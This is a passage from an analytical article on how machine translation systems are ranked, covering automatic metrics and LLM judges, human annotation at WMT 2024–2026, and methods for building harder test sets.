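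Optimisation can also bring real improvements. Cohere entered a version of Command A tuned for the contest, and the organisers also ran the ordinary version. People scored both in eight language pairs. AutoRank ranked the tuned version higher in all eight, and people gave it a higher average score in six. From English to Czech, for example, people gave it 82.6, against 76.4 for the ordinary version. In the other two pairs, people scored the tuned version lower. The difference was slight from Czech to German but large in Egyptian Arabic, where it scored 34.6 against 74.0.

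### How often do the rankings agree about the leaders?

Shy-hunyuan-MT is only one system, so its case doesn't show how well AutoRank orders the other top systems. The next table uses the results that Kocmi and colleagues published for six directions from English. It gives the share of system pairs that AutoRank and the average human score put in the same order, leaving out human translations and pairs with equal printed scores. The "ten best" are the ten machine systems with the highest human scores.

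| Target language | Pairs among the ten best | All other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 56% | 82% |
| Japanese | 69% | 77% |
| Russian | 52% | 85% |
| Czech | 78% | 81% |
| Ukrainian | 75% | 86% |
| Italian | 70% | 89% |
| All six | 67% | 83% |

In Chinese and Russian, AutoRank ordered the ten best systems little better than chance. Shy-hunyuan-MT doesn't explain this, since removing it slightly lowers agreement among the leaders, to 65%. Agreement falls because people also ranked it above most of the other leaders in every direction except Japanese.

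Some of the disagreement arises because many of the leading systems are so close that people couldn't separate them reliably. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that WMT's ESA scores left seven of eight sampled systems in a single cluster. Even a perfect metric would therefore fall well short of 100% agreement with the human ranking. But a buyer who uses AutoRank to choose between two leading systems has only about a two-in-three chance of picking the one that people scored higher.

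### What the WMT evaluation tasks found

In WMT's 2025 metrics contest, Lavie and colleagues compared 48 scorers with the human scores from the main contest. They used soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems. For single segments, they counted how often the scorer and the annotator agreed on which of two translations of the same source text was better, or agreed that the two tied, across all such pairs.

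The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs with reference translations. The last column shows the results of the system-level test without the translation systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics.

| Scorer | Systems | Segments | Systems, untuned only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.840 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 | 0.834 |
| GEMBA-v2 (GPT-4.1 mini) | 0.811 | 0.533 | 0.819 |
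| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.786 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.770 |
| CometKiwi (2022 version) | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.551 |

LLM judges were best at ranking systems, and simple reference-based metrics such as chrF were best at ranking single translations. CometKiwi hardly ranked the systems. A control given only the source text, which therefore could not distinguish between translations, scored 0.509. COMET did much better with the tuned systems removed, but still worse than chrF, so tuning explains only part of its weakness. The contest also had harder and longer texts and a wider range of languages than in earlier years.

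Coarse scores may be one reason the judges did worse on single segments. Averaging a system's scores smooths out the rounding and random variation that remain in each segment's score. According to *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, GEMBA-v2 scores each segment ten times and combines the results. It beat GPT-4.1 on segments with a smaller model.

Lavie and colleagues also estimated how large a lead must be for an 80% chance that people would find a significant difference too. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the lead must be 6.1 points, but a lead of 1.5 points is usually statistically significant by GPT-4.1's own scores. People would therefore often not confirm a lead of three points that is significant by those scores. In the main contest, GPT-4.1 scored six English-to-Czech systems within 6.1 points of the top.

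WMT (2026) announced a different design for the 2026 evaluation task. The human scores came from contrastive ESA, and the references were either human-corrected machine translations or model-generated texts. In the official results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces for eight priority language pairs, Gemini 3.6 Flash reached a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.924 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.920, compared with 0.862 for COMET, 0.822 for xCOMET-XXL and 0.724 for CometKiwi.

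LLM judges now also led on single segments, but WMT had replaced the segment-level measure, so this doesn't show that the judges had improved. More surprisingly, chrF scored 0.890 at the system level, close behind the best judges. References made by correcting machine output may favour chrF, since they probably resemble other machine output more closely than fresh human translations do.

A score above 0.9 can overstate agreement on the best systems because it covers every pair of systems, and most of those pairs are easy to order. The automatic evaluator FACET, which uses GPT-4.1 mini, ranked the WMT26 entries in 21 language pairs. The small open models were nearly always at the bottom, with average places between 22 and 29. The three leading systems, Wayfinder, Lumen and GPT-5.5, had average places of 4.5, 4.5 and 4.6. Wayfinder ranked first in four language pairs and 20th in Indonesian.

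### Unfamiliar languages and kinds of text

Trained metrics learn from past human scores, which mostly cover news and other general text in major languages. Lavie and colleagues note that these metrics do worse in domains missing from their training data. The metrics also tend to give low scores to any translation into a low-resource language, because past translations into those languages were bad.

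Much of the disagreement between automatic and human scores for Egyptian Arabic in 2025 arose because several systems translated into standard Arabic instead. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best xCOMET, MetricX and (jointly) CometKiwi scores, but people gave it 3.2 out of 100. GPT-4.1 did better as a judge, with the same top five machine systems as people, though in a different order. But it gave DeepSeek-V3 and Shy-hunyuan-MT almost the same score, 75.7 and 75.0, whereas people gave them 56.8 and 3.2.

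Serbian had a similar problem, since some systems wrote in the Latin alphabet when the task asked for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each scorer could pick out translations that an annotator had scored below 10. They used F1, which combines the share of these translations that the scorer found with the share of its picks that were correct. A second human annotator reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, COMET 42% and chrF 17%.

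Speech poses a different problem because the metrics use an automatic transcript with recognition errors as the source text. A system that also uses the recording may translate what the speaker really said and lose points for departing from the transcript.

LLM judges may also be unreliable for small languages. From English to Ladin, a small language of northern Italy, FACET ranked the open model GPT-OSS-120B first and a professional's translation 15th. Averaged over all language pairs, the same model came 18th. FACET had no human scores to check this against, but it seems more likely that the judge is poor at assessing Ladin than that the model is unusually good at translating into it.

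Scorers disagree on specialist text even when both languages are major ones. On HardMTBench, Li and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of only 0.704 between the system rankings from GEMBA-DA and xCOMET. With the same scorer, the correlation between rankings on HardMTBench and FLORES-200 was about 0.9, so changing the scorer affected the ranking more than switching from general text to law and medicine did. Determining whether GEMBA-DA's or xCOMET's ranking is more accurate would require human scores for the same translations.

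### Two LLM judges can reverse the order

LLM judges also disagree with one another about the newest systems. *Hy-MT3* averages each system's results over four groups of tests and reports them by two methods. The judges were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B for TransRubric, Tencent's own method, and gpt-oss-120b for GEMBA. Both methods pick the same four leaders, in exactly opposite orders:

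| System, with reasoning | TransRubric | Place | GEMBA | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.09 | 1 | 82.68 | 4 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 92.13 | 2 | 82.77 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92.08 | 3 | 82.96 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.84 | 4 | 83.25 | 1 |

Most of these gaps are tiny. The largest is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's lead of almost two points on TransRubric. That model is also one of TransRubric's two judges, so the scores it gives may be biased towards its own style.

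TransRubric had the best combined result on the WMT26 evaluation data, 0.832 against 0.830 for Gemini 3.6 Flash with an ordinary prompt. The Hunyuan team ran TransRubric on Gemini 3.6 Flash for that test, but used DeepSeek and Qwen judges to produce the scores in the table. The result is therefore weak evidence of TransRubric's accuracy with those judges. Changing either a judge's prompt or its model requires a new comparison with people.

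### Comparing translations in pairs

A judge that scores translations one at a time has to keep the same standard from one to the next. Showing it two translations together removes that difficulty, since it only has to say which is better. Wu and colleagues used this method to choose among candidate translations for their WMT26 entry:

1. Show the judge the source text and two translations, and ask for a winner or a tie.
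2. Ask again with the translations in the opposite order, because judges often favour one position.
3. Repeat this for every pair of candidates.
4. Give each candidate one point per win, subtract one per loss, and choose the highest total.

They tested the judges on WMT25 texts with human scores, about 200 each for Chinese and Russian. For each text, they drew eight systems' translations at random and compared the judge's order with the human order. The table gives Kendall's tau:

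| Scorer | English to Chinese | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, in pairs | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| GPT-5.4, in pairs | 0.226 | 0.297 |
| GPT-4o-mini, in pairs, no reasoning | 0.167 | 0.224 |
| CometKiwi-23-XXL, one at a time | 0.052 | 0.086 |
| MetricX-24-XL, one at a time | 0.049 | 0.063 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 used reasoning. Counting a tie as half right, Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed with people on 62% of the pairs in Chinese and 65% in Russian. CometKiwi agreed on 53% and 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the translations came from good systems, so the test is similar to comparing systems at the top of a leaderboard, but it ranks translations of single texts rather than whole systems.

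The experiment also doesn't show that comparing translations in pairs caused the gain. Wu and colleagues did not test the same language models scoring one translation at a time, so the gain may come from using a better model. In a more direct comparison at the 2025 evaluation task, Nvidia entered two versions of a Qwen3 judge, one of which scored translations relative to each other. That version did about as well as the other on both systems (0.737 vs. 0.736) and segments (0.391 vs. 0.399).

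Position bias depends heavily on the model. In Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning gave conflicting answers on 51% of pairs when the two translations were swapped, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did so on 14%. Conflicting answers count as a tie, so a judge with a strong position bias ties many pairs.

Pairwise judging requires many judgements for a large leaderboard. Comparing 20 systems in both orders takes 20 × 19 = 380 judgements per segment, while scoring them separately takes 20. On the 1,012 sentences of FLORES-200, that is about 385,000 calls instead of 20,000. Scoring every system separately and comparing only the leaders in pairs would take far fewer calls. With five leaders, the pairwise step adds 20 judgements per segment.

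A good judge can also become the next training target. Wu and colleagues chose their final translations with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and a close successor of that model had the best official result in the WMT26 evaluation task. If organisers rank systems with such a judge, entries that selected their output with a similar one will have an advantage, much as Shy-hunyuan-MT did.

### Where automatic scoring works well

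Automatic scoring lets a developer test every new version of a system on thousands of segments, which would be far too slow and expensive with professional annotators. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that open language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters rank systems better than traditional neural metrics do, so a large commercial model isn't always needed. A company can run such a model on its own machines and keep confidential texts in-house.

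TransRubric's scores are also repeatable. When the Hunyuan team ran it ten times on the translations from its trial with ten annotators, the scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, about a fifth of the figure for the annotators. This comparison favors TransRubric because every run used the same two models, while the annotators were ten different people, and a judge can repeat the same mistake in every run. TransRubric also picked the better of two translations in 59.9% of pairs, more often than seven of the ten annotators, even though the standard ranking came from revised versions of the annotators' own scores.

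Automatic metrics are most reliable when systems differ widely in quality. In Kocmi and Federmann's data, COMET rarely disagreed with people about system pairs whose human scores differed significantly. If the metrics cover the language and kind of text, a developer can usually rely on them to check whether a change has broken the system, and a buyer can usually rely on them to cut a list of 20 suppliers to six. For the final choice among those six, the buyer should use a scorer that none of the suppliers trained on and have people compare the translations.

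## Can human evaluation still separate the best systems?

Human evaluators can still pick a winner in most language pairs. In the WMT25 contest, 12 of the 16 pairs had a single first-place entry. But some of the winning margins were tiny, and other annotators who scored part of the same test set ranked the leaders in a different order. For 2026, WMT redesigned its human evaluation to focus on the strongest systems, and the average scores of the top four machine systems were still within about 0.3 points of one another.

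### The 2024 and 2025 winners

WMT's main contest adopted ESA in 2024. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) reported in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that ESA produced 37% more clusters than the previous protocol with half as many annotations. The best English-to-Spanish translations were nearly flawless, and the human references reached the top cluster in 7 of 11 language pairs.

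For WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues had people score about 19 entries in each language pair, nearly always including a human reference. Most of the annotators were professional translators or linguists, but some were students, researchers or paid bilingual crowd workers. They annotated every segment twice with ESA in 14 pairs and once with MQM in the other two. The organisers chose the half of the test set on which the translations differed most, to avoid spending money on sentences that every system translates alike.

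| Top of the human ranking | Language pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | English to Russian, Czech, Serbian, Bhojpuri and Maasai; Czech to German |
| Human reference alone | English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese; Japanese to Chinese |
| Algharb alone | English to Chinese |
| Shared by two to four entries | English to Italian, Ukrainian and Korean; Czech to Ukrainian |

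Excluding the human references, one machine system leads alone in 11 of the 16 pairs, but the size of the lead varies. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.3 points more than the next machine system in Icelandic and 6.2 more in Estonian, but only 1.2 more from Czech to German. Human evaluators tend to separate the leaders most clearly in languages with less training data, where the leaders differ most.

Human scores can also reach a ceiling. On fiction, the best entry scored more than 98 out of 100 in Bhojpuri, Serbian, Japanese and Chinese, which leaves a better entry almost no room to score higher. The organisers had too few stories to select difficult ones. Speech was harder, with best scores of 83.7 in Chinese and 86.3 in Japanese.

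For most segments in the contest, at least one system's translation scored 90 or more, though even the top system in a language pair often scored below 90. A user who could always pick the best translation would therefore usually get a very good one. This conclusion is probably too optimistic, because the highest of 19 scores is often one that an annotator happened to give generously.

### How far annotators agree

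All annotators for a language pair also scored the same batch of translations, so Kocmi and colleagues could measure agreement. The table shows the correlation between annotators' scores on that batch for nine of the pairs, next to the range of the entries' average scores in the contest.

| From English to | Annotators | Correlation | Entries' average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 | 0.9 to 78.5 |
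| Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 | 1.7 to 94.9 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 0.69 | 10.5 to 87.5 |
| Ukrainian | 2 | 0.64 | 79.8 to 90.3 |
| Italian | 7 | 0.51 | 53.4 to 79.4 |
| Russian | 6 | 0.36 | 56.2 to 83.4 |
| Japanese | 40 | 0.28 | 67.8 to 89.2 |
| Chinese | 39 | 0.23 | 70.5 to 88.4 |
| Maasai | 4 | 0.17 | 0.5 to 9.8 |

Apart from Ukrainian, agreement is high where the entries differ widely and low where they are close together. In Arabic, many systems wrote the wrong variety of the language, which any Egyptian reader would notice. The correlation of 0.96 is therefore little evidence that annotators would agree on GPT-4.1 and Command A, which scored 77.0 and 74.0. In Chinese, the annotators had to compare mostly good translations, so the correlation of 0.23 isn't proof that they were careless.

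Random errors largely cancel out over a system's 400 or so annotations, but a preference that several annotators share does not. For English to Czech and Czech to German, Kocmi and colleagues list only one annotator for each language pair and give no agreement figure, so Gemini's win in each pair may reflect that annotator's preferences.

### A second look at Serbian

The Serbian annotators had a correlation of 0.57, higher than in most pairs, but a machine translation researcher who checked their work found many doubtful annotations. The annotators left some non-existent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as errors. When a translation used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, they often marked every word as wrong and gave the translation a score anywhere between 10 and 90.

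The researcher therefore annotated 40 documents again, ten from each kind of text, in nine versions, eight by machine systems and one by a human translator. Gemini 2.5 Pro was again clearly better than the human translation, and the same version came last. But Claude 4 and the online service ONLINE-B, which had official scores of about 90, did much worse than before and were comparable to UvA-MT, which had an official score of 76. The human translation did better than before and was level with GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT.

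One person's view of 40 documents cannot replace the official ranking, and this annotator may have had preferences too. But in the official ranking, Claude and ONLINE-B scored about 14 points above UvA-MT, a much larger gap than usually separates leading systems.

### Why a human translation can lose

In WMT25, 15 language pairs had a human reference, but the reference reached the top cluster in only 6 of them. In English to Chinese, ten machine systems scored higher than the reference.

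Some references contain real mistakes. Different agencies translate different languages, and their translations don't go through the checks that a published book or a sworn translation would. In 2024, an LLM judge gave the Hindi reference a low score. The agency insisted that the translation was flawless, but human annotators later put it in the third cluster. In the 2026 contest, annotators found an average of 0.30 major errors per segment in translations that people had written from scratch.

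The choice of annotators also matters. For their contrastive ESA experiment, Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators score some of the English-to-Japanese segments from WMT25 again. These are the five entries that had scored highest in the contest, out of the ten in the experiment:

| Entry | WMT25 contest | New scores, one at a time | New scores, three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 89.2 | 75.5 | 81.3 |
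| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 80.4 | 83.2 |
| Algharb | 85.7 | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| Mistral-Medium | 84.8 | 70.9 | 76.1 |
| Command A, tuned for WMT | 82.2 | 76.5 | 78.1 |

Two professional evaluations of the same contest produced different answers about whether a human or a machine had translated best. The human translation won the contest by 3.4 points. When the new annotators scored one translation at a time, it came fifth of ten, almost five points behind Gemini, and Mistral-Medium fell from fourth to eighth. The new evaluation also left out fiction, used fewer segments and had more detailed scoring instructions, so differences in the annotators' tastes are only one possible cause.

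ESA and MQM have annotators mark errors but not unusually good translation. A translator who rewrites an English joke so that it works in Serbian gets no extra credit, and may lose points for departing from the source. The researcher who annotated the Serbian documents again also marked passages that were especially idiomatic but kept the full meaning. These made up 5.7% of the words in GemTrans's translations and 4.2% in the human translation, but about 1% or less in GPT-4.1's. Counting these words in a system's favour and errors against it put GemTrans fourth, ahead of GPT-4.1, although the official annotators had scored GemTrans 11 points lower. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the very high scores for fiction have a similar cause, since a translation can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice.

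A machine that outscores the human reference is not necessarily better than good human translators. In Maasai, Gemini scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human translation scored 9.6. A score that low for a professional's work suggests that something was wrong with either the translation or the scoring.

### Several translations on one screen

In contrastive ESA, the annotator reads the source document once, with two or more translations next to it in columns. They mark and score each translation as in ordinary ESA. An error in one translation can draw their attention to the same error in another, and they can go back and change earlier scores.

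Annotators give each translation its own score, so a system's overall score is still a plain average of these. If they only ranked the translations shown together on a screen, a good system that appeared next to excellent ones would look bad, and the organisers would need a statistical model to correct for which systems it was compared with.

Zouhar and colleagues varied the number of translations on the screen. They measured disagreement as the average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation. To measure what they call stability, they ranked the systems on random parts of the data and calculated the correlation (Kendall's tau-b) with the ranking on all the data.

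| Translations on screen | Seconds per translated segment | Disagreement, in points | Stability | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 0.802 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 0.786 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 0.813 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 0.797 | 1.6 |

Scoring three translations at once gave the best results and took 31% less time per segment than scoring one at a time. Evaluators can therefore collect about 1.45 times as many scores on the same budget. If each score is as informative as before, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √1.45 ≈ 1.2. This helps, but a gap that was half the size needed for significance would still be far from significant.

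The gain in stability, from 0.802 to 0.813, is small. The annotators also marked fewer errors when several translations were on the screen, although the method should make errors easier to spot. Part of the time saved may therefore come from less thorough marking.

Other evidence suggests that comparison helps annotators agree. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) found that annotators agreed more when they marked MQM errors in two translations side by side than when they saw one at a time. They also agreed more when they only chose the better of the two.

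A translation's score depends slightly on the other translations shown with it. In the experiment, a translation lost about half a point on average when a stronger one was on the same screen. If the program chooses at random which translations appear together, this affects all systems about equally.

### Spending more effort on the leaders

In WMT25, every system in a language pair received the same number of annotations, so annotators spent as much time on the entries at the bottom as on those competing for first place. For 2026, WMT announced that it would gradually sample weaker systems less and less. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) treats this as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins on the others. The procedure is roughly as follows:

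1. Have people score a few translations from every system.
2. Rank the systems by their average so far.
3. Draw the next translations mainly from systems near the top.
4. Update the ranking and repeat until the budget runs out.

Suppose that 20 systems compete for 8,000 annotations and that each system's share is proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. If the order stays the same, the first system gets about 2,220 annotations, the second 1,110 and the last 110, whereas an equal split would give each system 400. If individual scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the gap between the top two systems falls from 1.8 points under an equal split to 0.9, while the standard error for the bottom two rises from 1.8 to 3.3.

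This suits a buyer who wants the best system, but not a team that finished 18th and wants to know whether it beat the 19th. A good system with unlucky early scores may also drop down the list and then get too few annotations to recover. Strong systems appear next to other strong systems more often, which may lower their scores by a fraction of a point compared with the rest of the field. And because systems are scored on different segments, a fair comparison of two systems has to use only the segments they share.

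Both techniques are available in *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), a free annotation tool, so other evaluators can use them without building their own software.

### The 2026 results

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues named both changes in the subtitle of their WMT26 findings paper, *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, recalculated many of the results from the released annotations. They had a stake in the contest because they had entered PseudoRef, a system that used automatic metrics to choose among translations from seven models and was meant to produce substitutes for human references.

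The WMT26 release covers 48 systems in 23 annotation campaigns and contains 102,060 annotation items with 561,481 marked errors. The 14 ESA rankings of WMT25 took about 106,000 annotations, or roughly 2,100 hours at the average times the organisers recorded. The two totals are probably not directly comparable, because one WMT26 item seems to cover several translations on the same screen. An item contains 5.5 marked errors on average, while PseudoRef's translations had only 1.6 per segment.

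Kanojia and colleagues compared PseudoRef with the six strongest participants on shared segments. They did this separately for two groups of segments: those where PseudoRef had used a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, and those where it had used one by a smaller open model. Adding the published gaps to PseudoRef's own scores gives approximate averages for the six rivals over 16 language pairs:

| System | First group (4,912 segments) | Second group (2,541 segments) | Both |
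|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8 | 82.5 | 82.7 |
| TRIVE | 83.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| Wayfinder | 83.3 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Lumen | 83.5 | 80.4 | 82.4 |
| UvA-MT | 81.3 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 80.2 |

The top four systems rank in exactly reverse order in the two groups, and their scores over both groups are only 0.3 points apart. PseudoRef's average, from 7,666 segments, has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.6 points. If the top four's scores are similarly precise, their order is a matter of chance, but their lead of about two points over UvA-MT and GPT-5.5 is probably real.

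A system could still win clearly in one language, but each language has fewer annotations. In Armenian, with 691 segments, the interval around the gap between PseudoRef and the average of the six leaders extends about 1.5 points on each side. In Traditional Chinese, with 88 segments, it extends almost six points. Even the new design can confirm only fairly large leads for a single language pair.

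The ranking also depends on how the scores are averaged. PseudoRef ranked 13th of 44 systems with 75.8 points when every segment counted equally, but fell to 20th with 67.4 when Kanojia and colleagues averaged the segments within each document first. PseudoRef was weakest on speech, which made up a fifth of its segments but two thirds of its documents, because every speech document has just one segment while a software document can have up to 37. Machine translations that people had corrected rose from eighth place to second. Neither method is wrong, but averaging by document better suits a buyer who mostly translates videos, because it gives speech more weight.

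Translations that people had written from scratch ranked first under both methods. But they existed for only a few of the language pairs, so their average covers different text from the machines' averages and doesn't show that the human translators beat Gemini 3.1 Pro or Lumen.

### New models and later years

Human scores from different years' contests can't be compared directly, because the texts, annotators and instructions all change. The Japanese human translation scored 89.2 in the WMT25 contest and 75.5 in the later experiment, a bigger change than most systems could be expected to make in a year. To measure progress, organisers would have to include some of the previous year's systems in each new contest and have the same annotators score old and new translations together.

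Testing a new model between contests has the same problem. At WMT25, scoring one entry took about eight hours of annotators' time per language pair. But a score means little unless the same people also score the rivals, so comparing one new model with five leaders takes about 47 hours per language pair. A developer choosing among 20 versions of a model in ten language pairs would need almost 1,600 hours, even without scoring any rivals. Most of this testing therefore has to use automatic scorers on a fixed test set, which helps only if the texts are hard enough for good systems to make different mistakes.

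## How are harder test sets built?

A segment helps to rank systems only if some of them translate it better than others. Suppose that every translation of a segment either passes or fails, and that a share p of the systems pass. The variance of the results is then

variance = p × (1 − p)

This is highest, at 0.25, when half of the systems pass, and it is zero when all pass or all fail. Counting pairs of systems leads to the same conclusion. If k of n systems pass, the segment separates k × (n − k) pairs:

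| Systems that pass, of 10 | Variance | Pairs separated, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A segment that only one system fails separates as many pairs of systems as a segment that only one system passes. Replacing segments that every system passes with segments that every system fails would only turn a ceiling effect into a floor effect.

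A segment's usefulness also depends on which systems pass it. If ten of 20 systems pass a segment, those ten are probably the best. The segment then has the highest possible variance but doesn't help rank those ten against each other. Ranking them requires segments that about half of them pass.

Even that is not enough if luck decides which of them pass. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, treats a segment's difficulty and its reliability as separate quantities. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, use this version:

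chance of passing = c / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the segment's difficulty. The discriminability a determines how steeply the chance rises with ability, and c is the highest chance any system can reach, which may be below 1 if the source text is ambiguous.

Two strong systems with abilities of 1.0 and 1.5 have 38% and 62% chances of passing a segment with difficulty b = 1.25, discrimination a = 2 and c = 1. On an easy segment with b = −2 and the same a and c, their chances are 99.8% and 99.9%. If b is 1.25 but a is only 0.5, their chances are 47% and 53%, so the segment hardly separates the two systems even though its difficulty is ideal.

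Nobody knows a and b for a new text until many systems have translated it and someone has scored the results. Test makers therefore choose segments by some substitute:

| Method | Test set | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty sampling | WMT25 | Quality predicted from the source text |
| Diversity sampling | WMT25 | Differences between the systems' translations |
| Scoring by a language model | HardMTBench | A model's ratings of each source and reference |
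| Adversarial collection | Last Translation Benchmark | Failures of up to ten systems |

### Difficulty sampling

For WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues used sentinel-src-25, a neural network that predicts how well systems will translate a text from the source alone. It builds on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model. In training, the network receives a source text and the score that people gave to one translation of it, but never the translation itself. It can therefore learn only which kinds of text tend to get low scores. The organisers then proceeded as follows:

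1. Collect far more documents than the test needs.
2. Predict a score for every paragraph.
3. Average the predictions over each document.
4. Keep the documents with the lowest averages.
5. Read them and remove any that are ill-formed.

For speech, the organisers started with about 2,700 YouTube videos per language and took one clip from each. Sampling removed 90% of the clips, and the manual check kept about a third of the rest, or roughly 90. The final test sets contain between 59 and 86 clips. The organisers also used the method for news and social media posts, but they had too little text of other kinds to be selective.

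Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, tested an earlier version of the predictor, sentinel-src-24, on the WMT24 contest. The data covered English into eight languages and Czech into Ukrainian, with 11 to 16 translations of each text. For each system, they calculated the rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b) between the predicted scores of the texts and the human scores of that system's translations. They then averaged the correlations over systems and languages:

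| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The text's true average human score | 0.224 |
| sentinel-src-24 | 0.182 |
| Translations by four other systems, scored by xCOMET | 0.177 |
| Length of the text | 0.121 |
| Command A's rating, given the target language | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o's rating, given the target language | 0.080 |
| Complexity of the sentence structure | 0.080 |
| Rarity of the words | −0.040 |

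A correlation of 0.182 is weak. Ignoring ties, it means that the predictor picks the harder of two texts for a given system about 59% of the time. Someone who knew each text's true average score would do little better, at about 61%, because different texts are hard for different systems and a single number per text cannot reflect that. Among the translators compared, the highest correlation between any two sets of scores was only 0.221, for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. The correlation between human and machine translators was at most 0.137.

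The predictor's advantage over text length also depends on how people score the translations. MQM scores fall as errors add up over a long segment. On the part of the data with these scores, sentinel-src-24 reached 0.246 and length alone reached 0.222.

Even a weak predictor is useful when a test maker can choose from a large pool, because its errors partly cancel out over many texts. When Proietti and colleagues used the predictor to select the hardest part of the WMT24 texts, the average human score fell much further than with a random selection of the same size. Selecting by length or by a language model's rating hardly lowered the score. The researchers could not test sentinel-src-25, the version WMT25 used, on these data because it had been trained on them, so the evidence for that version is indirect.

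The researchers also read 200 texts that sentinel-src-25 had rated easy or difficult. The easy ones were mostly single words or simple sentences. The difficult ones included complex constructions, indirect speech and headlines, such as "Alex Bregman Predicted To Betray Astros, Sign With Shocking Blue Jays", which is about a baseball player changing teams.

### What the predictor misses or mistakes

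sentinel-src-24 prefers long texts. The correlation between predicted difficulty and length was 0.66. WMT25 averaged predictions over paragraphs, so the sampling may have favoured documents with long paragraphs over those with short but tricky ones.

A garbled source is also hard to translate, so a predictor trained on low scores might learn to select garbled text. Proietti and colleagues found no sign of this, since predicted difficulty was slightly lower for texts with more errors. But people had already vetted the WMT24 texts, so few garbled ones remained. The WMT25 speech clips came with automatic transcripts, in which a misheard word can turn an easy sentence into nonsense. This made the organisers' manual check important. They discarded two thirds of the selected clips, which suggests that many were unsuitable.

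The predictor also has no input for the target language, so it gives a sentence the same score for Czech as for Chinese. But to translate the English word "nurse" into Czech, a translator must choose between a masculine and a feminine noun, while Chinese has a neutral word.

sentinel-src-25 also learned from the mistakes of past systems. It was trained on human scores from contests up to 2024, so it may rate texts that only newer systems translate badly as easy. Zouhar and colleagues point out that this kind of selection can also be unfair, because if the training data includes a system's bad translations, the predictor will tend to choose texts that are hard for that system in particular. In the WMT24 data, sentinel-src-24 predicted the scores of the online service ONLINE-B better than those of most systems, and the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro worse than most. A test built with it could be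 unusually hard for ONLINE-B and unusually easy for Gemini 1.5 Pro, though the difference may be due to chance.

A test maker can also translate the candidate texts with four systems, score the translations, and keep the texts with the worst scores. This worked about as well as sentinel-src-24, but it is more directly unfair to those four systems because the test consists of the texts they translated worst. The method suits a contest in which none of the four will compete.

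The most serious limitation of difficulty sampling for ranking is that a difficult text may be equally difficult for every system. Predicted difficulty barely correlated with how much the systems' translations differed (0.01 by one measure and 0.09 by another). Difficulty sampling can remove segments that all systems pass, but it doesn't distinguish segments that half of them pass from segments that none pass.

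### Diversity sampling

WMT25 dealt with this in a second selection, after the systems had translated the whole test set. The budget allowed people to score only half of it, so Kocmi and colleagues chose the half on which the translations differed most:

1. For each source text, compare every pair of systems' translations with chrF.
2. Average the results.
3. Keep the texts with the lowest averages.

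With 18 systems, this takes 153 comparisons per text, but no references and no human work.

Zouhar and colleagues measured how much data such methods save, using nine language pairs from the 2023 contest. They selected between 5% and 50% of each test set and compared the human ranking on the selection with the ranking on the full set. The table gives the amount of data each method needed to match a random selection. In the last column, a neural network predicted the quantity from the source text because no translations existed yet.

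| Segments chosen for | With translations | From the source alone |
|---|---|---|
| Low average metric score | 85% | 107% |
| Widely varying metric scores | 81% | 97% |
| Agreement with the metric's overall ranking | 71% | 90% |
| Diverse translations | 77% | 79% |
| Difficulty × discriminability (a × b) | 87% | 92% |

With diversity sampling, 77 segments are about as informative as 100 random ones. For the same number of segments, the method reduces the standard error by a factor of only about 1.14.

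Choosing segments by predicted difficulty needed 107% of what random selection needed. This is a reason for caution about difficulty sampling, but it is not conclusive. The experiment used a different predictor, older systems and existing test sets, and it counted a selection as good if it reproduced the ranking on the full set. A test maker who finds the full set too easy may want a different ranking. Also, when the researchers selected whole documents, choosing those with low average scores worked slightly better than choosing for diversity.

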